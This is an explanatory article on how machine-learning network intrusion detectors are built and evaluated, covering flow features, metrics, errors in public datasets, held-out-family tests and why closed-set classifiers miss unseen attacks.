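# Machine-Learning Network Intrusion Detection and Unseen Attacks: Open-Set Recognition and Its Limits

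## How learning-based intrusion detectors work and how they are tested

A network intrusion detection system is software that monitors traffic on a computer network and alerts analysts when some of it resembles an attack. Operators usually place it at the edge of the network, where it receives a copy of every packet the firewall lets through. The oldest systems compare traffic with a list of known attack patterns. Since the 1990s, researchers have also built detectors with machine learning, by collecting examples of traffic and fitting a model that separates hostile traffic from ordinary traffic.

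A learning-based detector depends heavily on its training examples. Public training data cover a limited number of attack families, which are groups of attacks that share a label, such as denial of service (overloading a server until it stops responding) or port scanning (trying a machine's network ports in turn to learn which services it runs). An attack whose family is missing from the training data is an unseen attack, and many detectors cannot report that an input matches none of the classes they were trained on. Open-set recognition is the branch of machine learning that develops models that can do this. Judging how well it works on network traffic requires knowing what a detector receives and returns, and how far to trust published scores.

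### From packets to a verdict

Computers exchange data in packets. Each packet has a header, which holds addresses and control flags, and usually a payload, which holds the content. A detector can read the payloads, but *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) explains that this has become harder because fast networks carry too many packets, reading content invades privacy, and encryption hides most of the content. Most learned detectors therefore work on flows. A flow summarizes one network conversation, covering all packets that share the same two addresses, two ports and protocol within some period of time.

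When a laptop fetches a web page over TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, it sends a packet with a SYN flag to open the connection. The server replies, data pass in both directions, and each side sends a packet with a FIN flag when it has finished. A program called a flow meter opens a record at the first packet and labels that packet's direction "forward". It updates its counters with every later packet, closes the record when the connection ends or a time limit runs out, and then computes statistics. CICFlowMeter, the tool behind two of the datasets below, produces more than 80 statistics per flow. The table compares a few invented values for the web page with those for a single port-scan probe that the target refuses with an RST (reset) packet.

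| Feature | Web page | Port-scan probe |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1.8 s | 0.0004 s |
| Forward packets | 14 | 1 |
| Backward packets | 22 | 1 |
| Forward payload bytes | 1,960 | 0 |
| Backward payload bytes | 26,400 | 0 |
| Mean gap between packets | 51 ms | 0.4 ms |
| FIN flags | 2 | 0 |
| RST flags | 0 | 1 |

Careful researchers delete the addresses and timestamps before training, because a model could otherwise memorise which machine the attacks came from. They rescale the remaining numbers and feed each row to the model, which returns a score, such as 0.03 for the web page and 0.98 for the probe. With a threshold of 0.5, only the probe triggers an alert.

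The row does not record what the page contained, so an attack that consists of a malicious string in a web request can affect the row only through sizes, counts and timing. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, found that a flow-based classifier still recognised cross-site scripting, an attack of this sort, surprisingly often. Campos suspects that the classifier had learned an artefact of how the dataset's makers generated the attack, and would miss the same attack if a different tool produced it.

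### What detectors train on and what they return

| Detector | Built from | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Signature engine | Rules that people write for known attacks | The matching rule, or nothing |
| Binary classifier | Flows with the label "benign" or "attack" | A score for "attack", cut at a threshold |
| Multiclass classifier | Flows with the label "benign" or an attack family | One class from the training list |
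| Anomaly detector | Benign flows only | A number for how far a flow departs from benign traffic |

Snort and Suricata are the best-known signature engines. They precisely detect what their rules describe but miss everything else. In *VX-One*, Santillana (2026) ran Suricata with 52,674 rules on five days of test traffic, and it detected between 0.2% and 2.2% of each day's attacks, even with access to the payloads. Much of that traffic consisted of floods and scans, whose individual connections contain little for a rule to match.

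Binary and multiclass classifiers differ more in their labels than in the models they use. Either can be a random forest (many decision trees that vote), a boosted-tree model such as XGBoost (trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones) or a neural network. A multiclass model typically gives each training class a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one, and returns the most probable class. It is a closed-set classifier, meaning that it must assign every input to one of its training classes, so it labels an unseen attack as either a known attack family or benign. A binary classifier is similarly but less strictly limited, because its "attack" class in practice means the attacks in its training data.

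Anomaly detectors learn without attack examples. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a flow to a few numbers and then rebuilds it. After training on benign traffic, it rebuilds familiar flows well and strange ones badly, so the rebuilding error serves as the anomaly score. An isolation forest splits the data at random and gives higher scores to flows that take fewer splits to separate from the rest. All attacks are new to such detectors, but so is some harmless traffic, and they may flag either.

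### Measuring mistakes

The detection rate, which many papers call recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of attack flows that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign flows that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. Precision is the share of flagged flows that are attacks, and the F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). With several classes, researchers compute F1 for each class and average the scores. A macro average counts every class equally, while a weighted average weights each class by its number of flows, so an attack family with a dozen flows barely affects it.

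AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn attack flow scores higher than a randomly drawn benign one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including those no operator would use, a detector can have a high AUROC and still catch very few attacks at a usable threshold.

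Suppose a test set holds 1,000 benign flows and 100 attack flows. Of the benign flows, 950 score below 0.5. The other 50 are odd but harmless, nightly backups perhaps, and score between 0.85 and 0.95. Ten of the attacks score 0.99 and the other 90 score 0.8. Each of the ten outranks all 1,000 benign flows, and each of the 90 outranks 950 of them, so

AUROC = (10 × 1,000 + 90 × 950) / (100 × 1,000) = 0.955.

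The detector catches only ten of the 100 attacks when an operator accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, despite that seemingly excellent result. A 1% rate allows ten false alarms here, which puts the threshold somewhere among the backups, above the other 90 attacks.

The problem also shows up in the false-positive rate at 95% detection, which is the share of benign flows that a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of attacks. In the example, the threshold must drop to 0.8, so all 50 backups trigger alerts and the rate is 5%.

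Published results show that a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks or flag many benign flows. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026), XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.949 on port scans absent from its training data but caught only 10% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. On the UNSW-NB15 dataset, Santillana measured an AUROC of 0.983 for a small neural network that had to flag 12% of benign flows to catch 95% of attacks. Papers on open-set recognition use the same measures, with unknown inputs in place of attacks and known inputs in place of benign traffic. They differ on whether the 95% refers to known or unknown inputs, so their figures are not always comparable.

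### The public datasets

Real network traffic is private and rarely labeled, so researchers mostly rely on a few public datasets recorded in laboratories. NSL-KDD, the oldest still in wide use, is a cleaned-up version of the KDD Cup 1999 competition dataset. It sorts attacks into four families: denial of service, probing, remote-to-local (an outsider gains access to a machine) and user-to-root (an ordinary user gains full control of one). *ST-GAT* (2026), a paper on a graph-based detector, lists the known faults of these early benchmarks, including unrealistic proportions of attack to benign traffic and the absence of encrypted traffic.

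Three newer datasets carry most of the evidence in current papers.

| Dataset | Flows | Attack labels | Largest attack family | Smallest attack label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 2.5 million | 9 | Generic, 215,481 | Worms, 174 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 2.8 million | 14 | Denial of service, 251,723 | Heartbleed, 11 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | over 16 million | 14 | Distributed denial of service, 1,263,933 | SQL injection, 87 |

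UNSW-NB15 dates from 2015. Its attack families are Generic, Worms, Exploits, Fuzzers (programs that bombard a service with random input), DoS, Reconnaissance, Analysis, Backdoors and Shellcode. Its official split uses only part of the data. Santillana counts 149,039 flows for training, 26,302 for validation and 82,332 for testing.

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded the CIC-IDS2017 dataset over five working days in July 2017. Automated agents imitated office users while the researchers launched password-guessing attacks, denial of service with several tools, distributed denial of service from many machines, port scans, botnet traffic and attacks on web applications. The dataset also has very few examples of two other attacks, Heartbleed and Infiltration. Heartbleed exploits a bug in the OpenSSL encryption library that lets an outsider read a server's memory. In Infiltration,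 a victim opens a malicious file, and the attacker then works from inside the network.

CSE-CIC-IDS2018 repeats much the same plan over ten days at a larger scale. It used 50 attacking machines against an organisation of 420 machines and 30 servers, according to *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS*, a page by its makers at the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. According to the same page, the makers labelled flows using the attack schedule and the addresses, ports and protocol involved, without inspecting each flow.

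Two papers that name CIC-IDS2017 may not have used the same data. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared the class counts reported in papers with those in the original release and found differences, including whole classes that some papers had left out.

### Errors in CIC-IDS2017 and the corrected releases

For several years researchers trusted the dataset. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined the raw packets and the source code of CICFlowMeter, and found that a large part of the data resulted from a misunderstanding of TCP.

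A TCP connection closes when both sides have sent a FIN packet, but CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN. The remaining packets, usually just an acknowledgement and the second FIN, opened a new flow that inherited the original's label. Engelen and colleagues call these leftovers "TCP appendices" and found that they made up 25.9% of the dataset. Appendices contain no attack, but their features varied by class because different attack tools close connections differently, and a random forest used those differences to tell the classes apart. CICFlowMeter also failed to end a flow at an RST packet, and a timed-out appendix could reverse the direction of the next flow, so that some attack flows were labelled "benign".

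The labels were also faulty because they marked all traffic between attacker and victim within a time window as an attack, including connections that carried no data. When a denial-of-service tool brought the web server down, its later connection attempts failed but still counted as attacks. About two thirds of the botnet connections had been rejected. The team repaired the flow meter, regenerated the flows, and gave empty attack flows a separate "Attempted" label.

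| Label | Original | Flow ends repaired | Empty attack flows set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoS Hulk | 230,124 | 159,048 | 158,469 |
| PortScan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 159,023 |
| DDoS | 128,022 | 95,123 | 95,123 |
| Bot | 1,956 | 2,208 | 738 |
| Web brute force | 1,507 | 1,365 | 151 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 679 | 27 |
| Infiltration | 36 | 48 | 32 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 12 |
| Heartbleed | 11 | 11 | 11 |

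The repairs raised a random forest's F1 score on botnet traffic from 0.60 to 0.99, and on cross-site scripting from 0.18 to 0.79. The weighted average over all classes stayed at 0.99, which helps explain why the errors went unnoticed for so long. One fault remained because it was in the attack itself. The team judged that the Hulk tool, which generated the largest attack class, was too badly implemented to work as intended.

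Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues (2023), in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 Dataset and the Significant Differences in Detection Performances*, also reported out-of-order packets, duplicated packets, and attacks that the makers carried out but did not label. Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-based anomaly detection across datasets of varied integrity*, applied a similar clean-up and found that duplicates made up between 3.6% and 6.1% of the packets on the four days with attacks. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended the audit to CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and found further errors in how the makers ran, documented and labelled the attacks. They then rebuilt both datasets. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists the rebuilt versions as Improved CIC-IDS2017 and Improved CSE-CIC-IDS2018, alongside LYCOS-IDS2017, which was made with a rewritten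 flow meter.

Pekar and Jozsa object that commercial flow meters commonly end a flow at the first FIN or RST, so the corrected tool follows the TCP standard but departs from what an operator's equipment would record. They also found single flows with more than 100 FIN or RST flags in two corrected releases. Their random forest scored high on all five versions they tried, both faulty and corrected. This could mean that the errors matter little, at least for this model, but it is equally consistent with the model using the shortcuts that the 2021 audit found. An overall score cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

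Correcting a dataset does not add attacks to it. Zaro counted 11 Heartbleed flows, 36 Infiltration flows and 104 flows across all web attacks in the Liu release, and left Heartbleed and Infiltration out of every experiment. If a test set has three Heartbleed flows, the detection rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%.

### Random splits and near-identical flows

Researchers test a detector by training it on one part of a dataset and scoring it on the rest. They usually split the data at random, often 70% to 30%. This is sound when examples are independent, but network flows are not, since one run of a password-guessing tool opens thousands of connections with nearly the same sizes, counts and timing. A random split puts some of these connections in the training set and others in the test set, so the detector has to do little more than recognise near-copies of its training examples.

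Some of the traffic is highly repetitive. After Zaro removed 384,746 exact duplicates from the Liu release, only 7,695 distinct port-scan flows remained. In *Pillars of Sand*, Engelen, Flood and colleagues examined 67 attack classes across five datasets in 2022. They judged that 22 of the classes consisted mostly of traffic repetitive enough to make classification considerably easier. For almost every class, the attack's features barely overlapped with those of benign traffic. A small neural network exceeded 95% accuracy on nearly all classes after at most 200 examples.

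Campos measured how much the random split inflates scores by holding out whole attack campaigns, so that no flow from a tested campaign appeared in training. Where the data did not mark campaigns, Campos used calendar days. On the original CIC-IDS2017, the best binary F1 score fell from 0.997 to 0.596, with a detection rate below one half. On the Liu release, the best score with the same procedure was 0.949, so the dataset's errors and the leaky split had made each other's effects worse. Some of the fall came from unseen attack tools rather than from removing the leak. The denial-of-service attacks used different tools, and holding out one campaign sometimes left no example of its tool in training.

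A temporal split trains on earlier traffic and tests on later traffic, and its difficulty depends on where the cut falls. Zaro trained on the earliest 70% of each family and tested on the latest 30%. Detection of known attacks stayed at 99.5% for a random forest and 99.8% for XGBoost, but dropped to 96.2% for a neural network. The false-positive rate rose from its 1% target to between 1.4% and 1.6%. When a family has only one campaign, as distributed denial of service does in CIC-IDS2017, this split divides a single attack, so near-copies still appear in both the training and test sets.

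Santillana split the same dataset by whole days and got much worse results. XGBoost's AUROC fell from 1.0000 under a random split to 0.637, and no useful threshold caught 95% of the attacks. The test day included an attack family that was absent from the training days, so day-by-day results like these reflect both changes in traffic and new attacks. The usual way to isolate the effect of new attacks is a held-out-family test, which removes one chosen family from training and keeps the network the same.

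## What counts as an unseen attack

Papers use "unknown" and "zero-day" for four kinds of novelty, and a held-out-family test measures only one of them. A detector that handles one kind may fail on another, so a score means little unless the reader knows which kind the researchers tested.

### Four kinds of novelty

| Kind | What is new | What the detector has already seen | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
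| New variant | The tool or its settings | Other attacks of the same family | A denial-of-service tool missing from the training data |
| Absent family | The whole family | Other families, and benign traffic from the same network | Port scans, for a detector trained on floods and password guessing |
| New vulnerability | The flaw that the attacker exploits | Possibly very similar traffic | The first attacks on a flaw that nobody has disclosed |
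| New network | The machines, users and recording equipment | The same attacks, recorded elsewhere | A familiar flood, or harmless office traffic, at another organisation |

Only an absent family is an unseen attack in the strict sense. The boundaries are less clear than the table suggests.

Whether an attack counts as a new variant or as part of an absent family depends on how finely someone has labelled the data. In 1998 MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency. One test attack, mailbomb, sends about 10,000 identical emails to one user within seconds. The laboratory classed it as denial of service, and the training data held plenty of other denial-of-service attacks but no mailbomb. Mailbomb is therefore a new variant if the data is labelled by family, but an absent class if it is labelled by attack type. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues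 report in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* that almost all the detectors missed it. Most also missed a version of an old attack that differed from the training examples only in the size of the files it downloaded.

An attack family can also be nominally unseen while the training data still contains a similar one. A researcher who removes distributed denial of service from CIC-IDS2017 still trains on floods from single machines, which may teach the detector most of what it needs to recognize the distributed attacks.

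Whether a vulnerability is new is a separate question, because it depends on what defenders know. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) follows the US standards agency NIST in defining a zero-day attack as one that targets a previously unknown hardware, firmware or software vulnerability. If a researcher removes Heartbleed from CIC-IDS2017 and trains a model on the rest, Heartbleed is unseen but is not a zero-day attack, because defenders had known about the flaw for years when the dataset's makers recorded the attack. Conversely, a zero-day attack may produce flows much like those in the training data. Once someone publishes the flaw, the attack is no longer a zero-day attack, even though its flows are the same as before.

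The loosest use of "zero-day" covers anything that looks different on another network. In *A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System*, Hossain, Turja and colleagues (2026) ran an anomaly detector on each of two datasets of attacks on internet-connected devices. They measured the distance between the anomalies from one dataset and those from the other, and kept about 10,000 of the most distant as likely new attacks. TCP floods, an old form of denial of service, made up 57% of them. The distance between two recordings also depends on the devices, the normal traffic and the software that computed the flows, so a familiar attack can be far from its counterpart in the other dataset.

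Hossain and colleagues then tested a second model, which chooses how to respond to each flow, and report that it detected 93.94% of zero-day attacks. For that test, they labelled every point at or above the 80th percentile of distance as a zero-day attack. The figure therefore measures how well the model reproduced a distance rule, and is weak evidence that it can detect new attacks. Their own check of the distance measure gave an AUROC of 0.505, about the same as chance. They blame the small share of benign flows, but AUROC does not depend on the ratio of attack to benign flows.

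Benign traffic can also be new. When an office adopts a new video-call service, the service's flows may resemble nothing in the training data. A detector that reports them as unknown has correctly identified new traffic, but it hasn't found an attack. A test that credits the detector for every unfamiliar flow it reports would therefore count these false alarms as successes.

### The first tests with new attacks

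Lincoln Laboratory's 1998 evaluation established the practice of testing detectors on attacks absent from their training data. The laboratory built an isolated network that imitated a small Air Force base, with software that simulated hundreds of users, and launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types against it. Six research groups received seven weeks of labelled traffic to train and tune their systems. They then ran the systems on two weeks of unlabelled traffic without knowing which attacks it contained.

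A second evaluation in 1999 tested new detectors, included Windows machines among the targets and deliberately focused on new attacks. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues report in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* that only a few of these new attacks appeared in the training data. Two of the three training weeks contained no attacks. These weeks were meant for anomaly detectors, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*. The table gives detection rates for the best systems when they raised no more than ten false alarms a day.

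| | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Research groups | 6 | 8 |
| Training and test data | 7 weeks and 2 weeks | 3 weeks and 2 weeks |
| Attack types | 38 | 58 |
| Old attacks detected | 63% to 93%, depending on the family | 72% on average |
| New attacks detected | Below 25% for denial of service and remote-to-local; about the same as old attacks for probes and user-to-root | 19% on average |

The 1998 results differ so much between attack families because some new attacks produced traffic much like that of old ones. The new probes used the same protocols and services as the old probes. The new user-to-root attacks exploited different flaws, but many still ended, like the old ones, with the attacker opening a command line with full privileges over telnet, an unencrypted remote-login service. New remote-to-local attacks mostly used different services and mechanisms from the old ones. The three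 best general-purpose systems missed all four attacks that the laboratory had invented for the test, and five of the eleven others that were absent from training.

The 1999 average comes from only 45 new attacks, four of which were probes, and it mixes two causes of failure. Some systems had no rule that matched a new attack, which is a failure to generalise. Others did not monitor the protocol that the attack used, which training could not fix. Most of the systems relied on hand-written rules, so these evaluations are better evidence about test design than about modern learned detectors.

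The KDD Cup 1999, a data-mining competition, brought this idea to machine learning. Its organisers turned the 1998 recordings into about five million connection records for training and about two million for testing. The UCI KDD Archive's task description, *Intrusion Detector Learning*, lists 24 attack types in the training data and 14 more that appear only in the test data. It also warns that the test data have a different probability distribution. A fall in accuracy could therefore come from the new attack types or from changes in the proportions of the old ones.

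All 38 attack types belong to the four families that NSL-KDD inherited, and all four families appear in training. A detector trained on the four family labels and evaluated on the official test set is therefore being tested on new variants of known families, even if the paper calls them unknown attacks. The data have other faults. *KDD Cup 1999*, a page from the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, notes that denial of service makes up 71% of the test set. In the underlying DARPA recordings, a single header field (the packet's remaining lifetime) was often enough to separate attacks from normal traffic.

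### The held-out-family test

Lincoln Laboratory had to create and launch new attacks, each of which took between a week and a month of work. A held-out-family test takes much less work because it uses an existing dataset and hides part of it from the detector.

1. Choose one attack family, such as port scanning, and delete all its flows from the training data. Keep the benign traffic and the other families.
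2. Delete the same family from any data used to select features, adjust the model or set the threshold.
3. Train the detector, then fix its threshold, for instance at the value that flags 1% of benign flows set aside for this purpose.
4. Run the detector on test flows from the held-out family, and on benign test flows to check the false-positive rate.
5. Put the family back, remove another one and train a new detector from scratch.

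The detection rate for a held-out family *f* is

*D*(*f*) = (test flows of *f* that the detector flags) / (all test flows of *f*).

Leaving each attack family out of training in turn gives five detectors for a dataset with five families, and each detector has a rate for the family it did not see. Zaro's XGBoost model scored 10% on port scans when they were left out. That rate is best compared with the rate for port scans when the training data include them, because a detector may also do badly on a family it has seen.

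The second step is easy to neglect. If researchers try several thresholds and keep the one that catches the most held-out port scans, they have used the port scans to build the detector. Labelling errors cause a subtler leak. Deleting an attack's flows by label leaves behind any that the dataset mislabels as benign, and the detector learns from these to treat the supposedly unseen attack as harmless.

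Researchers must also decide what counts as a success. Suppose a multiclass model trained without port scans labels one as denial of service. An analyst would still get an alert, so the scan counts as detected in a test that only separates attacks from benign traffic, but it counts as an error in a test of open-set recognition because the model should have rejected the flow as unknown. The same outputs can therefore receive a high score in one paper and a low score in another.

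The network, users, recording equipment, flow meter and labeling method are the same in training and testing. If the detection rate falls when a family is removed from the training data, the missing examples are therefore the likely reason. But it is hard to remove a family without also changing the size and balance of the training data, and the change depends on the family. Removing Generic from UNSW-NB15 takes out over a thousand times as many flows as removing Worms.

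The held-out family is an imperfect substitute for a kind of attack that appears after an operator has installed the detector. The researchers know the family exists, and the features they use may come from earlier work on the complete dataset. A real network also changes over time, whereas the benign traffic in this test stays much the same. The attacks in public datasets generally use published tools and known flaws, so the test does not simulate a zero-day attack in NIST's sense.

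The choice of which attack family to hold out can affect results as much as the choice of detector. A held-out family is easier to detect when a close relative remains in training, as with the two kinds of denial of service in CIC-IDS2017, or the new probes of 1998. It is harder to detect when it resembles benign traffic. One of the attacks that Lincoln Laboratory invented passed commands through what looked like ordinary web browsing, and all of the leading systems missed it. Very small families, such as Heartbleed, give noisy results. An average hides these differences. A detector that catches every attack in four families and none in a fifth has a mean detection rate of 80%. Papers that hold out a single family, or only the largest ones, don't show how well the detector would do on the rest.

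### What real zero-day attacks look like

Whether held-out families resemble the attacks that defenders fear is partly an empirical question. To study it, Jibunoh and colleagues gathered 42 zero-day incidents from a four-year period, using vulnerability databases and security companies' reports. They included any event that could reasonably count as a zero-day attack, however it worked. For each one, they recorded the root cause and the route of attack, and asked what was new about it. They then added 380 records from Google's Project Zero and 892 from the website Zero-Day.cz, both public collections. After removing overlaps, they had 937 distinct vulnerabilities.

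One study found that every documented incident involved an undisclosed vulnerability, but that what the attacker did with it was not necessarily new. Its main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library. An attacker could supply text that made the library fetch and run code from another machine. Running code on someone else's server is one of the oldest goals in hacking, so only the vulnerability that allowed it was new.

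The three sources do not support this finding equally. Both public collections list only software vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before disclosure, so every record involves a new vulnerability, and the collections cannot show whether other kinds of zero-day attack exist. They also contain none of the hardware flaws that account for almost 17% of the 42 incidents. The claim about familiar behaviour therefore depends mainly on written descriptions of the 42 incidents. Jibunoh and colleagues did not compare the incidents' network traffic with any detector's training data.

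Jibunoh and colleagues argue from these records that behaviour-based detectors may be worse at catching zero-day attacks than claimed. Such detectors look for departures from normal traffic or for resemblance to known attacks, and researchers usually test them on simulated or relabelled attacks whose behaviour is new to the model. A real zero-day attack has a new cause, which need not produce unusual traffic. The paper lists Heartbleed, flaws in login services and abuse of the business logic of cloud services among the attacks that often look statistically normal. A high score on unusual traffic would then be little evidence that a detector can catch attacks like these. Jibunoh and colleagues would prefer to use machine learning to find vulnerabilities before attackers do, and cite Anthropic's Mythos model, which found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system.

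Some of their supporting evidence is weaker than the main argument. They note that Log4Shell existed for more than eight years without a reported detection by any learning-based system, but a flaw that nobody is exploiting produces no attack traffic to detect. They also infer from short patching times, with a median of nine days in the Google records, that many supposed zero-day detections really happened after disclosure, but how fast a vendor repairs a flaw does not show how anyone discovered the attack.

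However, a detector may not need to recognise a new flaw if attackers who exploit it then behave as attackers usually do. The KDD Cup description attributed a version of this view to some experts, who thought that most novel attacks were variants of known ones and that the signatures of known attacks could catch them. The 1998 evaluation gives this view some support, since the best systems caught new user-to-root attacks about as often as old ones by detecting what happened after the break-in.

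Familiar behaviour should help a detector when it resembles an attack the detector was trained on, but not when it resembles ordinary use. Most of the examples that Jibunoh and colleagues give resemble ordinary use, though they also write that most zero-day attacks ultimately follow familiar attack patterns, which supports the reply. The 1998 success does not transfer easily to flow-based detectors, because the 1998 systems could read the contents of telnet sessions and, in some cases, the victim machine's logs, neither of which a flow record contains.

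### How often attackers need something new

Recent attacks suggest that attackers can do a great deal of damage without new vulnerabilities. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post about intruders who run attacks with AI agents. The NCSC had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September. The agents made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It added that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that basic security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

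This is good evidence that new vulnerabilities play a small part in this wave of attacks, but weaker evidence about detectors. The NCSC described the flaws and tools, and exploiting a known flaw can still produce flows that a given training set lacks. An agent that searches a network exhaustively and at high speed may generate packet counts and timings that differ from those of the tools researchers recorded in 2017, which would make it a new variant. The NCSC also called the activity noisy and easy to detect, though it warned that this may change. Quieter attacks are less likely to appear in incident reports, so the reports may undercount them.

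The balance could shift as AI systems get better at finding flaws. An NCSC assessment of the years to 2027 expected AI tools to increase attacks on known vulnerabilities in unpatched systems, but expected the most significant development to come from AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of flaws. On 1 December 2026, a week after its post on familiar weaknesses, the agency reported "a significant step up in cyber capability". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had not planted a flaw for them to find.

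## Why detectors trained on known attacks miss new ones

A classifier trained on labelled traffic learns the boundaries between the classes in that traffic. It learns what attacks have in common only if that is the easiest way to separate the examples. This limitation has no effect until a flow belongs to a class that was not in the training data.

### The closed-world assumption

Nearly all classifiers rely on the closed-world assumption, which some papers call the closed-set assumption. According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), this means treating the classes in the training data as the only ones that exist, so training a model on cats and dogs implicitly assumes that there are no other animals.

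The assumption follows from how classifiers divide up their inputs. Each flow can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per feature. Training draws boundaries between the points of different classes, and everything on one side of a boundary gets that side's label, including regions where no training flow lies. A support vector machine, for instance, separates two classes with the surface that leaves the widest margin between them, which cuts the whole space in two. A neural network classifier usually divides the space among a fixed number of classes. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a review of such methods, calls this practice "unwise and improper" because finite training data leave huge regions unexplored. Decision trees cut the space into boxes, but the outermost boxes extend without limit, so a flow with far more packets than any training flow lands in the same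 box as the largest training flows.

A detector with only two classes can still miss new attacks, even though every flow is either benign or part of an attack. *A Survey of Stealth Malware* (2016) points out that each class covers many subclasses, some of which will be missing from the training data. If packet rate alone separates the known attacks from office traffic, nothing in training pushes the model towards a broader rule. Adding more kinds of attack helps, but nobody can collect examples of everything that might appear on a network.

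### How an unfamiliar flow gets a high probability

A multiclass neural network first computes a score for each class and then converts the scores to probabilities with a function called softmax. For *K* classes with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, the probability of class *j* is

*p*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₖ)).

Softmax probabilities always add up to one across the classes, so they cannot show that an input fits none of them. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019), which proposes a replacement for softmax, identifies this as a problem for any input that had almost no chance of appearing in the training data.

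Suppose a network gives two flows the following scores.

| | Benign | Denial of service | Port scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flow: score | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| First flow: exp(score) | 54.6 | 2.72 | 1 |
| First flow: probability | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Second flow: score | −6 | −9 | −10 |
| Second flow: exp(score) | 0.00248 | 0.000123 | 0.0000454 |
| Second flow: probability | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The second flow scores ten lower than the first for every class. This multiplies every exponential by the same factor, exp(−10), which cancels out in the division. If a high score means that a flow fits a class well, the second flow fits all three classes badly. The network still assigns benign a 94% probability because the probabilities depend only on how the scores compare with each other, and benign is the least bad fit of the three.

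Looking at the raw scores does not fully solve this problem. Standard training computes the loss from the network's probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores, so it does not force the scores of an unfamiliar flow to be low.

The probability can even rise as a flow gets further from the training data. Take a detector with a single feature, packets per second, and training flows that range from 0 to 200. Suppose the attack score exceeds the benign score by 0.05 × (rate − 100). At 140 packets per second, the difference is 2 and the probability of an attack is 0.88. A harmless backup at 300 packets per second lies well outside the training range, but the difference is now 10 and the probability is 0.99995. Similarly, an attack far on the benign side of a boundary can be classified as benign with high confidence. A tree model's output instead stays constant beyond the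 last split, no matter how far the flow is from the training data.

### Four detectors and six held-out families

The closed-world assumption makes such mistakes possible but does not determine how common they are, because an unseen attack may well fall on the correct side of the boundary. In November 2026, Zaro used a held-out-family test on the corrected Liu release of CIC-IDS2017 to measure how often this happens.

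Zaro tested four binary classifiers, which were a random forest with 100 trees, XGBoost with 300 trees, and two neural networks, a 1D-CNN and an FT-Transformer. The 1D-CNN slides small filters along the list of features. The FT-Transformer represents each feature as a vector and learns which features to combine. Each classifier received 82 features per flow and trained on 80,000 benign flows and up to 15,000 flows from each attack family. Zaro set each detector's threshold so that 1% of another 20,000 benign flows scored above it, and repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds. The seeds changed the split, the sampled flows and the models' starting values.

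With all six families in the training data, every detector caught at least 99.9% of attacks. Zaro calls these figures a ceiling because the random split put near-copies of training flows in the test set. The next table gives the average detection rate for each family when the detectors were trained without it.

| Held-out family | Test flows per seed | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
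|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 5,000 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed denial of service | 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scan | 2,309 | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 2,080 | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attacks | 32 | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| Mean of the six | | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

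Four detectors that performed almost identically on known attacks differed by more than 50 percentage points on unseen ones. Much of this difference does not show up in AUROC. On held-out families, AUROC averaged 0.963 for the random forest and 0.966 for XGBoost, even though XGBoost caught about half as many attacks as the random forest.

Weighting each family by its number of test flows, which favours the two large denial-of-service families, raises the mean rates to 85.1%, 70.0%, 37.0% and 37.1%. The tree models stay ahead of the neural networks, but XGBoost does much better than with equal weights. Using a random split matters less here than for known attacks because the held-out family is absent from training however the data is split. When Zaro trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, the means were 69.6% for the random forest, 37.2% for XGBoost and 18.2% for the 1D-CNN.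 That run did not include the FT-Transformer.

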